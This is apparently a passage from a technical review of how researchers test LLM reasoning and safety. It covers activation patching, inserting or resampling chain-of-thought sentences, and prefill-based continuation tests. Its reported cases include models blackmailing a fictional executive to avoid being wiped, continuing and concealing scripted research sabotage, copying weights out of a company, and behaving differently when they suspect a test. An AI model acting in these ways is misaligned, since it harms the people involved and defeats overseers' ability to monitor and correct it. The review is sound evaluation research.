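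Direct tests of this kind are few and recent. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026), the same prompt leads to a correct answer in one run and a false one in another. The researchers copy an activation from one run into the other at a chosen layer and step, then let the model continue. They test whether an activation from the correct run can correct the false answer, and whether one from the false run can make the correct answer false. Control conditions test whether any disturbance, or an activation from an unrelated correct answer, would have the same effect.

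This design suits long answers, but a failed rescue is hard to interpret. The false words written before the patch remain in the context, and their stored activations influence every later token. One corrected activation may be too little to outweigh them, even if it has a large effect when the context contains no false words. Some false runs would also recover by chance, and sampling many unpatched continuations from the same step would show how often that happens.

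*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copies activations from a run with written reasoning into a run without it, and examines the text that follows. The patches often changed that text substantially. But one of the paper's measures records only how far the model moves from its original answer. If that answer was "18" and its probability falls from 0.90 to 0.05, the patch counts as strong whether the model now gives the right answer, a different wrong answer or nonsense. Telling these apart requires reading or grading the new text.

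A third study, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026), patched several attention heads in sequence on 32 short mathematics problems. Activations from the same problem moved the model towards its step-by-step reasoning, and those from a different problem did so more weakly. The heads may therefore carry general information about how to reason as well as the content of one problem. With 32 problems, though, each one accounts for about 3 percentage points, so small differences between conditions mean little.

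## Testing claims about reasoning by editing or resampling it

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. The model reads this text as it continues, so a researcher can test whether a step matters by changing the words, without editing activations directly. The result is hard to interpret if the model processes the changed words differently from words it wrote itself.

### Inserting a mistake

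Lanham, Chen and colleagues ran an early version of this test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They had a 175-billion-parameter chat model reason through multiple-choice questions, usually in three to six sentences. One question was what share of a population owns at least four televisions, given that 30% own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered 7.2%. A second model then rewrote one sentence of the reasoning, changing 24% to 20%, and the original model continued from there. It got 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

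If a model's answer changes when a mistake is added to its written reasoning, the model is probably using that reasoning. Lanham and colleagues take an unchanged answer as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, meaning that the model had effectively settled on the answer before it wrote the reasons. Averaged over where the mistake was added, roughly 52% of answers changed on algebra problems and 7% on easy science questions. The low figure makes sense because the model got 96% of those science questions right with or without reasoning.

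The high figure probably includes some noise. The model solved only 43% of the algebra problems, so its answers likely varied from run to run, and some would have changed even if the model had continued from the same point without a mistake.

### What an unchanged answer can mean

The test assumes that the model accepts the inserted sentence as part of its own reasoning. A model that notices the mistake and fixes it will also give the original answer, however much it relies on what it writes. If the answer depends on the edited step in a share $u$ of cases, and the model repairs a share $r$ of the mistakes, then, ignoring noise,

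$$\text{share of answers that change}=u\,(1-r)$$

With $u=0.8$ and $r=0.6$, only 32% of answers change. A researcher who ignored repair would conclude that 68% of the reasoning was post-hoc, when the true figure is 20%.

Current reasoning models often recover from errors and irrelevant text inserted into their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted the correct reasoning of nine open models at five points, using problems that all nine could solve. They inserted a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, random characters, a paragraph of Wikipedia or the start of reasoning about something else, then sampled eight continuations. In most conditions, a majority of the continuations reached the correct answer on nearly every problem. The two strongest models stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps,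 with time to reason after each.

The repair is often visible in the written reasoning. In undisturbed reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about what came before. The share jumped right after an insertion and returned to normal within about five sentences. One model wrote "Wait" even after a correct step written by another model, then checked the step and accepted it. Repair can also happen without a visible correction. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that often answer correctly even though the written reasoning remains corrupted.

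Other experiments suggest the opposite. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, put unhelpful text at the start of the reasoning, such as a complete wrong solution or a passage about a different question. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92% of its original value. Large models almost always recognised an irrelevant passage when asked about it, but often continued it when it appeared in their own reasoning. The researchers read 30 cases in which a 70-billion-parameter model failed after a short irrelevant opening. In 28, the model continued the irrelevant line of thought, and in almost all of them it rechecked something, but only within the wrong problem.

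Much of the disagreement probably comes from how much of the model's own reasoning was in the context. Von Recum and colleagues usually changed one step and kept the model's correct work before it, whereas Yang and colleagues gave the model none of its own reasoning to return to. The two studies' results are also closer than their main findings suggest. In von Recum and colleagues' test on logic problems, adding "Wait" after an unrelated passage one-tenth of the way through raised recovery by an average of 20.5 percentage points, so recovery without it must have averaged below 80%.

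Whether a model corrects an error also depends on whose turn contains it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical mistakes either in the user's message or in the model's own answer, and tested 14 open models without reasoning training. The measure is

$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{\text{success rate when the mistake is in the model's turn}}{\text{success rate when it is in the user's turn}}$$

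A model that reached the right answer 80% of the time when the mistake was in the user's turn and 28% when it was in its own would have a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot was 64.5%, and appending "Wait" to the mistake cut it by 89.3%. So these models often went along with a mistake they were able to correct because it was in their own turn.

Tsui argues that the test needs inserted mistakes, since a model may leave its own mistakes uncorrected because it lacks the relevant knowledge. When the models were given their own natural errors in a user's message, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This supports the argument, but it also means that the inserted mistakes were much easier to catch than the ones models miss in ordinary use.

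These results suggest that inserting mistakes was a better test of the chat models of 2023 than it is of reasoning models, which correct more of them. The same difference appeared in the running-total experiments, where a history full of wrong answers did not affect thinking models.

### Whether models notice the edit

A model could also treat edited reasoning differently because it recognises the tampering. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four large open models from OpenAI, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba could detect such edits. The researchers altered half of the reasoning texts and asked the model whether each was intact. Without a warning that the text might have changed, the models did no better than chance. When warned, they usually did only slightly better than chance, even when the researchers had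 deleted the second half of the reasoning or swapped in another model's.

The models were about as good at spotting changes to another model's reasoning as to their own. When told that a step had been inserted, they located it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, but only because the step was irrelevant to the question. They located deleted or paraphrased steps in a low single-digit percentage of cases.

This is somewhat reassuring for anyone editing the reasoning of open models, though closed frontier models may resist altered reasoning more. It doesn't show that the edit is harmless. A model can behave differently after foreign text, such as a paraphrase of its reasoning, without being able to report that anything is wrong. Lanham and colleagues found that paraphrasing the reasoning barely affected accuracy, and concluded that the exact wording carried little hidden information. But in von Recum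 and colleagues' reasoning models, paraphrasing reduced accuracy more consistently than any other edit. The paraphrases were meant to preserve the content, but they removed most expressions of doubt, which the models needed. The models then continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in only 7.6% of later sentences. In seven of the nine models compared, the remaining reasoning also became 22% to 62% shorter.

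### Sampling the replacement from the model

Macar and colleagues propose letting the model write the edit. In their main scenario, the model plays Alex, an AI that handles email at a fictional company. At 4:53 pm, Alex reads that the company will wipe it at 5 pm. The emails also reveal that Kyle, the executive in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. For each of four open reasoning models, the researchers collected 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail, cut each one at every sentence, and sampled 100 continuations. A judge model then sorted the final responses into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail. A related scenario concerns whistleblowing, in which the model reports someone's private misconduct to others.

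The edits were the deterrent sentences described in the first section, which expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, considered consequences, paused, questioned the plan or suggested an alternative. Off-policy edits were handwritten, taken from another model, or taken from a different run of the same model. For on-policy edits, the researchers sampled candidate sentences at the chosen point and kept those close to the intended meaning.

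Macar and colleagues call text on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it at that point. The model need not have sampled it, so a handwritten sentence could qualify if it was likely enough. They tried something close to this by having an AI agent write insertions while checking their probability under the model. These insertions still had less effect than resampled sentences, so a high probability is apparently not enough to match the effect of resampling.

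The largest differences were in the final outcome. Off-policy sentences mostly had little effect on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing, while resampled sentences had larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. Choosing random positions instead of the most influential ones gave a similar pattern. The results for the text immediately around the insertion are less clear. This table adds changes of plan and results on mathematics problems to the "no effect" rates from the first section. In the remaining cases, the model responded to the sentence but kept its plan.

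| Source of sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: new plan | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: new plan | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: new plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Same model, other run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
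| Resampled in place | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, all four kinds of sentence changed the plan at about the same rate. Resampling mainly turned cases with no effect into cases where the model acknowledged the sentence and carried on.

An edit can also change the model's plan without deterring it from harmful action. In one example, the handwritten sentence "But wait, is this really the right approach?" led the model to drop the idea of obtaining Kyle's passcode and consider exposing his behaviour to get him removed. Under the local measure, this edit counts as a success, even though the model was still considering acting against Kyle. Off-policy sentences may also shift the plan for only a few lines before the model returns to its old one, which would leave the final outcome unchanged.

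On mathematics, the ranking partly reverses. Resampled sentences were the most likely to have no visible effect, and handwritten ones the least likely. However, resampled sentences had the highest average effect on a separate scale from 0 to 5, at 3.84 compared with 3.49 to 3.59 for the others. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. Models also write remarks like "let me check that" so often in mathematics that adding one more may have no effect. The advantage of resampled text in the blackmail scenario can't be assumed to hold elsewhere.

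### Deleted sentences that come back

Resampling can also measure how much an existing sentence matters. A simpler method stops the model partway through its reasoning and forces it to answer, but *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can mislead. If the model always writes some necessary step late, forced answers will be wrong at every point before that step, so earlier sentences that set it up will appear useless.

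They instead define a sentence's counterfactual importance by letting the model finish. Let $S_i$ be the original sentence, $T_i$ the one the model writes when it resamples from that point, $A$ the final answer when $S_i$ stays, and $A'$ the answer after resampling. Then

$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D\big(p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\,\Vert\,p(A)\big)$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $T_i\not\approx S_i$ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. Without that condition, a replacement that says the same thing in other words would make an important sentence look unimportant. On 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems, forced answers gave the most weight to calculations. Counterfactual importance gave more to planning and to expressions of uncertainty, which often determine what the model goes on to calculate.

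The model may still bring up the deleted idea later. To measure this, Macar and colleagues resample from the deleted sentence and look for its closest match in the new text. If the match is close enough, they resample again from there. Resilience is the number of times the idea comes back before it disappears, so an idea that returns after two rounds of resampling but not after a third has a resilience of 2. A stricter measure, importance++, uses only continuations in which the idea never returns:

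$$\text{importance++}(S_i)=D\big(p(A'\mid T_j\not\approx S_i\text{ for all }j\ge i)\,\Vert\,p(A)\big)$$

An invented example shows how far the two can differ. Suppose Alex writes "Kyle's affair gives me leverage", and 80% of continuations end in blackmail. The researcher deletes the sentence and samples 90 continuations that begin with something else. The idea returns later in 60 of them, and 48 of those end in blackmail. It never returns in the other 30, and only three of those end in blackmail.

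- Ordinary importance compares 80% with 51 out of 90, or 57%, which gives a divergence of 0.14.
- Importance++ compares 80% with 3 out of 30, or 10%, which gives 1.15.

The ordinary measure makes the idea look minor because the model usually has it again.

The stricter measure can err in the other direction, because it selects runs by what happens later. For example, if Alex turns to writing a farewell email, it will neither raise the idea of using leverage nor blackmail anyone. The farewell may explain both, so the absence of the idea didn't necessarily cause the better outcome. Resampling wherever the idea returns, instead of discarding those runs, should reduce this problem but can't remove it.

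### Self-preservation statements

The best-known use of these measures is to study why models blackmail. Macar and colleagues found that statements such as "My primary goal is survival", which often appear in Alex's reasoning and read like a motive, had little effect on the decision to blackmail. They were the easiest sentences to remove, with a resilience of about 1 to 4 in all four models, and their importance++ was only 0.001 to 0.003. For scale, a fall in the blackmail rate from 80% to 77.5% would give about 0.002. Sentences that formed a plan, such as one proposing to email Kyle about the affair, mattered more. Inserting statements about survival also had almost no effect, whether or not the model itself had sampled them at that point in its reasoning.

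This is good evidence that the sentences have little effect in these scenarios. It is much weaker evidence about the model's motive, because removing a sentence leaves the emails about the wipe in the prompt and the model's trained tendencies in its weights. A model could act to preserve itself without saying so. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and don't claim that it settles the question. All kinds of sentence scored about equally on the ordinary importance measure, so the contrast with planning sentences also depends on the stricter measure and its selection problem.

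### What resampling leaves out

Resampling and handwriting answer different questions. Let $Y(h,s)$ be the rate of blackmail when the model continues from prefix $h$ followed by sentence $s$. For a handwritten sentence $s^*$ and for resampled sentences with meaning $m$, the effects are

$$\Delta_{\text{hand}}=Y(h,s^*)-\bar Y(h)\qquad\qquad\Delta_{\text{resampled}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi(\cdot\mid h,\,m)}\big[Y(h,s)\big]-\bar Y(h)$$

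Here $\bar Y(h)$ is the rate when the model picks its own next sentence, and $\pi(\cdot\mid h,m)$ is the distribution of sentences it would write at that point, restricted to those that mean $m$. The function $Y$ is the same in both, so only the choice of sentence differs.

That choice may account for much of the gap in the blackmail scenario. The off-policy examples are mostly generic, such as "But I'm not sure", while one resampled example, "However, that's speculative", responds directly to Alex's speculation that someone else might have Kyle's passcode. A person who read the reasoning carefully could write a similarly specific sentence, but nobody has tested whether it would work as well as a resampled one.

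Resampling measures what happens when this model comes to doubt its plan at this point. It does not measure the effect of doubts the model would never have. If a thought has a 1-in-10,000 chance of appearing at some point, a batch of 100 candidates will contain no example 99% of the time. The points where a matching sentence appears may be the ones where the model was already unsure of its plan, so averaging over them can exaggerate the thought's effect elsewhere. A fair comparison of editing and resampling would insert both kinds of sentence at the same points and report how many candidates it took to find a match.

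A forecast also has to account for how rarely the thought arises in use. Some questions are about text the model didn't write. For example, a developer who wants to know whether a misleading web page will derail an agent's reasoning has to insert the page, because the agent won't write it.

### Foreign text that does change answers

The claim that models largely ignore off-policy text doesn't hold in general, and some of the evidence against it comes from Macar and colleagues themselves. They gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they picked one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then placed its first sentence, its first two sentences and so on after the same question without the hint,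 and sampled 100 continuations each time.

The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was mostly gradual, with no single sentence responsible, and the model didn't immediately backtrack. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases many small choices. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the hint was present. The informal blog post *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning* extends the test to two smaller models and finds that the bias carries over.

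The experiment shows that reasoning from another context can change an answer. It is less clear that the gradual rise reflects the hint's influence, because any reasoning that ends at B should make B more likely as more of it is included, even if the model reached B through a mistake unrelated to the hint. Transplanting unhinted reasoning that reached the same wrong answer would show how much of the rise to expect without a hint.

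Very short passages from another model can also affect the result. In *It Takes 8 Tokens*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard mathematics problems it had failed in four attempts. Given eight more attempts, it solved 18.08% of them at least once. This rose to 23.16% when a Gemma model, weaker at mathematics, wrote eight tokens after Qwen's first 50 and Qwen then continued. It was 26.55% with 16 Gemma tokens and 24.29% with 32. Wang and colleagues argue that Qwen's own samples tend to repeat the same wrong approach in different words, and that a few words from another model can push it to a different approach.

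The percentages fit a set of 177 problems, so the eight-token gain would be only nine extra problems, and its exact size is uncertain. A problem also counts as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds, so more varied attempts could raise the score even if the typical attempt is no better. The result still matters for anyone relying on resampling alone, because Qwen rarely found the useful openings itself. Inserting eight tokens of Gemma's text from an unrelated problem would show whether Qwen benefits from Gemma's ideas or from any interruption.

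## Running and reading safety evaluations that use prefills

The continuation evaluations introduced in the first section start a model partway through misconduct and measure whether it carries on.

### Why evaluators supply the misconduct

Evaluators would rather see whether a model starts misbehaving by itself, but leading models rarely do so in tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and three Claude models work as research assistants inside a simulated AI company. Each task gave the model a chance to undermine safety research, for example by doing a poor job on training data meant to change its own behaviour. An automated grader flagged some transcripts as sabotage, but every one that people checked was a false alarm.

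A sabotage rate of zero is good news, but it can't rank the models or show that the grader would catch real sabotage. Souly and colleagues had no confirmed case to tune their grader on, so they relied on people reading transcripts. A prefill that begins the sabotage guarantees that every run contains some.

### The AISI continuation test

Kirk and colleagues ran both kinds of test on four newer Claude models, including pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Their 297 scenarios varied the purpose of the research, the method, and whether the work threatened the tested model's continued operation. The model carried out each task from start to finish without human help. In the unprompted test, none of the four sabotaged anything. The grader flagged a few cases, but human reviewers attributed them to grader errors.

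In the continuation test, a separate model wrote realistic transcripts in which an agent intends to sabotage the research and begins doing it. The researchers cut these transcripts at various points and gave the tested model the first part as its own task history. They checked whether the tested model raised and corrected the problem or actively continued the sabotage.

| Model | Unprompted sabotage | Actively continued sabotage |
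|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | None found | 7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | None found | 4% |
| Opus 4.6 | None found | 3% |
| Opus 4.7 | None found | 0% |

Small differences in this table may be noise. With 500 independent inputs per model (an invented number), the 95% interval for the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 would run from about 1 to 7 points. The one-point gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 could easily be due to chance, and Opus 4.7's zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6%. Inputs cut from the same transcript are not independent, so the uncertainty is larger than it would be with the same number of independent inputs.

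Mythos Preview also disguised its sabotage more often than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Kirk and colleagues looked at cases where the history contained reasoning about sabotage and the model continued it. Mythos Preview's visible output didn't match its reasoning in 65% of these cases, compared with 5–8% for the other two models. They don't know why. Mythos Preview may be more inclined to hide what it is doing, or better at imitating concealment already in the history. Testing it on histories with and without concealment would help to separate these explanations.

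### What a continuation rate estimates

The 7% figure is an average over one collection of scripts, cut at points the evaluators chose. Suppose a model continues after 2% of early cuts and 12% of late ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives 7%, while a test with 80% early cuts gives 4% for the same model. Reporting the rate separately for early and late cuts would avoid this problem.

In their study of prefill awareness, Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with 500 synthetic transcripts of agents committing misconduct, such as copying a model's weights out of a company or accessing data without permission. They cut each transcript just before a late act of misconduct, so the history usually contained earlier misconduct, and graded only the model's next response. About 6% of GPT-5.2's responses were misaligned, compared with 8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 24% for the larger Claude Sonnet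 4.5 and 42% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. The scripts, cuts and graders differ from AISI's, so these rates are comparable across models within each test but not between the two tests.

A response can also pass this test without mentioning the earlier misconduct, because the grader counted a response as aligned if it dropped the misconduct and got on with the user's task. Claude Opus 4.5 acknowledged the misconduct in about 48% of cases, and most models did so in fewer than 10%. A company that relied on its agents to report sabotage would need to know this acknowledgement rate.

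How often a model commits sabotage in deployment depends on how often it starts as well as how often it continues, as the example in the first section showed. Zero cases in 297 unprompted scenarios would be compatible with a starting rate of about 1%, if each scenario ran once and the runs were independent. Multiplying that 1% by Mythos Preview's 7% continuation rate gives 0.07%, but this is not an upper limit on continued sabotage, because the 7% comes from scripts the model didn't write. The calculation also leaves out sabotage that stops after one step, which may already have done its damage.

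Kirk and colleagues give two reasons to run the test anyway. First, a company may use several models, so one could inherit a task that another has begun to sabotage. The scripted history would then closely resemble what happens in use. More generally, scripted assistant text occurs in deployment wherever users can supply it. Second, models that continue sabotage may also be more likely to start it in untested situations. That would make the test much more valuable, but Kirk and colleagues say the relationship is still unclear.

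### Testing whether models recognise supplied text

A model may drop a sabotage plan because it objects to sabotage, or because it can tell that it didn't write the plan. Wang and colleagues call the ability to tell supplied or altered assistant text from a model's own "prefill awareness". Misconduct is poor material for measuring it, since a well-trained model should back away from misconduct whoever wrote it. They therefore built their main test from harmless preferences:

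1. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 either/or questions, such as whether the model would choose a wildflower garden or a manicured lawn. The researchers removed duplicates, which left 1,527.
2. Each model answered seven rephrasings of every question. The researchers kept only the questions on which it made the same choice all seven times. Opus 4.5 had 652 of these.
3. The model then wrote a passage on request, arguing either for its usual choice or for the other option. Another model checked that the passage clearly leaned the intended way.
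4. The researchers inserted the passage into the model's reasoning, the start of its visible answer or an earlier turn, and let the model continue.
5. A judge recorded resistance if the model's final answer departed from the position in the passage. The researchers then asked the model whether any of its text had come from someone else. An answer of "not me" counted as detection.

In the main test, the model wrote the inserted passages itself in response to a different prompt, so they are, in the first section's terms, the model's own text from another context. When the model answers "not me", it has therefore detected that the passage doesn't belong in this conversation, rather than recognised another author's writing.

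Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 67.6% on passages placed in its reasoning that argued against its usual choice. If $d$ is the share of prefills it flagged and $f$ is its false positive rate, which was zero in this test, then

$$0.676=\tfrac12\big[d+(1-f)\big]=\tfrac12(d+1)\quad\Rightarrow\quad d=0.352$$

It detected about 35% of the prefills, roughly half the 67.6% that a reader might mistake for the detection rate. Detection was about 35% for prefills at the start of the visible answer, but only 9% for those in an earlier turn.

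These rates come from a question that required an immediate answer. With the strongest elicitation Wang and colleagues tried, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of prefills placed in its reasoning. Letting it think before answering helped more with these prefills than explaining in detail how prefills work. For prefills in an earlier turn, neither change raised balanced accuracy above 72%. When the question didn't mention tampering, detection fell below the original rates in every setting. A single figure for "prefill awareness" therefore means little without the wording of the question.

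### Why detection and resistance need separate measures

It would be natural to expect models to resist the prefills they detect. But across all models, placements and directions, the correlation between detection accuracy and resistance was only 0.08. Opus 4.5 often did one without the other:

| Where the prefill was | Detected but followed | Resisted but not detected |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
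| Start of visible answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

Detection and resistance also respond to different features of the text. The odds that a model resisted a passage were 6.5 to 32 times as high, depending on the model, when the passage argued against its usual choice. When other models reworded the passages without changing the argument, Opus 4.5's odds of detecting them rose almost fivefold, but its resistance barely changed once the analysis accounted for whether the passage argued against its usual choice. Style seems to matter most for detection, and content for resistance, at least in the Claude models. Gemini 3 Flash's detection depended on which way the passage argued and not on its style.

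A model that departs from the position in inserted text may still treat that text as its own. In one example, Wang and colleagues inserted praise for a manicured lawn into an earlier turn. Opus 4.5 then switched to the wildflower garden and explained that its "first answer", which it had never given, had leaned towards the conventional choice.

This matters most when the content is dangerous. The researchers repeated the test with 331 questions about ethics and about traits such as power-seeking and willingness to deceive. With prefills in the reasoning, Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, while its balanced accuracy at detecting them fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, close to chance. When it objected, it usually blamed a leading question or called the earlier text its own mistake. This is some of the best evidence that a model can reject a bad prefill without recognising that the text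 was prefilled, though the test covered short answers, not long agentic tasks.

### Other explanations for a high detection rate

In the continuation test, the researchers asked Opus 4.5, after it had responded, whether it had written the earlier messages. It correctly said "not me" for 88% of the misaligned transcripts. But the test had no controls, so nobody knows how often Opus 4.5 would also disown misconduct of its own. A model that denied all misconduct would get a perfect score on this test, even though it would never recognize its own.

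Tests on harmless transcripts suggest that this worry is justified. On SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a transcript as their own if the repair had succeeded. Gemini claimed one successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, adding, "I remember the whole thinking process." Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful repairs. If failure makes models disown a transcript, misconduct may well do the same.

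Formatting can also reveal that a transcript was prefilled. The hidden tags mentioned in the first section were coded message identifiers from Inspect, AISI's testing software. Opus 4.5 disowned 34% of the chat transcripts with the tags and 10% without them. On SWE-bench, the tags seemed to have a small effect in the opposite direction, but with only 47 transcripts in each condition, that could be noise.

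The 95% figure has a similar weakness. Developers of closed models don't let outsiders write into a model's hidden reasoning, so Wang and colleagues put a marked block of "thinking" in the visible answer instead. When Opus 4.5 explained how it had detected these prefills, it cited odd structure 97% of the time, mostly the visible marker. These explanations may not reflect the real cause, but they are a good reason not to apply the 95% figure to prefills in a more natural place.

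A further test gave 14 models the same 198 conversations, with one assistant turn replaced in some versions, to remove differences between tasks. Opus 4.6 was best at rating how likely a turn was to be a replacement, with an AUROC of 0.80, while three older GPT models did worse than chance. Even the original turns came from existing collections of conversations, though, so the task was to spot a turn that didn't match its surroundings. When the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversations, each model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of responses.

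*Prefill awareness*, an earlier AISI post by Africa, Souly and colleagues, concluded that the ability to detect prefills was inconsistent across models and datasets and shallow, and that it rarely appeared spontaneously in normal conversation. The later study, by several of the same researchers, emphasizes the danger more, but much of its evidence fits the earlier description. Detection still varies widely between settings, often depends on superficial clues and seldom appears unless someone asks. In the later study, though, some Claude models do better when asked.

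### Asking a model about a harmful reply

Smaller open models also do not reliably identify harmful prefilled replies as unintended. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, tested ten such models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. For each of 1,085 harmful requests, they prefilled a compliant opening and let the model finish the answer. They then asked the model, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Among replies where the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models labelled an average of 25.3% as intended.

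A model might deny meaning anything it says, so that figure has to be compared with the rate for ordinary replies. Qwen3-14B claimed to have meant 12.7% of its prefilled replies and about 87% of its ordinary ones, so its answers distinguished the two. The models with 3 or 4 billion parameters claimed both kinds at similar rates, or claimed the prefilled replies more often.

The answers also depended heavily on the question. When Nguyen and colleagues asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply, three Qwen models almost always answered no, with or without a prefill, even though they had often said they didn't mean the prefilled replies. Their explanations for not meaning them mostly mentioned safety or refusal, so "I didn't mean that" may express disapproval of the reply more than knowledge of where it came from.

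### How recognition and scripts bias the result

Recognition will usually make a model look safer than it is. Let $d$ be the share of scripts a model recognises, $c_r$ its continuation rate on those, and $c_u$ its rate on the rest. The test reports

$$c_{\text{test}}=d\,c_r+(1-d)\,c_u$$

Suppose the test gives a rate of 3%. If the model recognises 80% of the scripts and never continues those, its rate on the others is 15%. If recognition makes no difference, the rate is 3% for recognised and unrecognised scripts alike. Evaluators can't tell these cases apart from the overall rate, and the 15% could be closer to what the model would do with a plan of its own. Asking the model whether it wrote a script doesn't settle the value of $d$ either, because the question may prompt suspicions that didn't affect the continuation, or fail to reveal a mismatch that did.

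Research on models that suspect they are being tested supports this direction of bias. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models controlling simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected an evaluation, compared with 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, since the most obvious hazards could prompt both suspicion and caution. Stronger evidence comes from steering experiments cited in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), in which changing a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests.

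AISI's scenarios can have this problem even without a prefill. Kirk and colleagues found that, when asked, all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use. Opus 4.7's perfect result could therefore reflect better values, recognition of the script, recognition of the test, or some combination.

A script can also produce misconduct that the model would never start itself. The chat models Tsui tested often went along with a mistake in their own turn, though they could correct the same mistake in a user's message. Models may go along with bad behaviour in their own turn in a similar way. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 would generally continue an attempt to copy itself out of the company's control once it believed it had started one. Anthropic described this as the model deferring too much to a past instance of itself.

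These two biases don't cancel out, because they affect different estimates. A developer can't treat a continuation rate as a cautious overestimate of every risk. As in the first section's example, the rate can greatly overestimate how often a model will commit sabotage in use and still underestimate how often it will continue sabotage it began itself.

### Choices that make the test more informative

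Prefilled text should resemble the tested model's own writing. Evaluators can show the model that writes the prefills samples of the tested model's ordinary work and have it write the assistant's messages in the same style. In the preference test, Wang and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 five of its own untampered answers to imitate when it wrote the passages. Its detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for prefills in the reasoning, from 35% to zero for those at the start of the answer, and from 9% to zero for those in an earlier turn. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) instead takes most of its inserted phrases from reasoning that the tested model had written. When a prefill contains misconduct, evaluators also need to check that restyling hasn't made the misconduct milder. A model that fails to report a prefill may still process it differently from its own text, as the work on activations showed.

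Where evaluators can insert text depends partly on what developers allow. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) dropped eight test instructions for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash because these models don't accept a partly written answer. Haiku 4.5 was the only model in the study that accepted one. For many current models, outside evaluators must therefore insert complete earlier turns. Opus 4.5 detected this kind of insertion least often in the preference test, so the restriction may do little harm to continuation tests.

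Before running the full test, evaluators should check the raw requests for hidden tags and changes to tool calls. They can also load the model's own transcripts through the same software and ask the model whether it wrote them. If the model denies writing text that it accepted as its own in the original conversation, the software is a likely cause.

Benign controls show how often a model disowns text it did write. The controls should use the same kinds of task as the continuation test and include both the model's own transcripts and other models', with similar success rates in both groups. If a model disowns 88% of scripted misconduct and 80% of its own failed but honest attempts, its balanced accuracy across the two sets is only 54%. Results from one kind of task may not apply to another. When asked a simple question about authorship, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on SWE-bench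 and 52% on ordinary chats. Minor lapses the model commits on its own, such as claiming to have run a test it skipped, would be an even better control for misconduct.

Evaluators should let the model finish its continuation before asking it who wrote the preceding text, because a warning at the start changes the behaviour being measured. When Wang and colleagues warned Opus 4.5 about prefills, its resistance to passages that argued against its usual choice rose by 17 to 45 percentage points. In the earlier-turn version of the test, the warning also raised the rate at which it abandoned its own untampered answer from 1% to 12%.

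The report should give detection and resistance separately, along with the continuation rates for scripts the model labeled as not its own and for those it labeled as its own. Suppose a model continues 3 of the 300 scripts in the first group and 22 of the 200 in the second. The overall rate is 5%, but it is 1% in the first group and 11% in the second. This gap doesn't prove that recognition made the difference, because the scripts in the second group may simply contain milder misconduct, which the model is more likely to continue. Evaluators can test whether recognition matters by restyling the same scripts until detection falls and then measuring continuation again. When Wang and colleagues' style matching nearly eliminated detection in the preference test, resistance fell by less, which means that much of the resistance didn't depend on the model being able to report the prefill.

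## Forecasting deployed behaviour from replayed conversations

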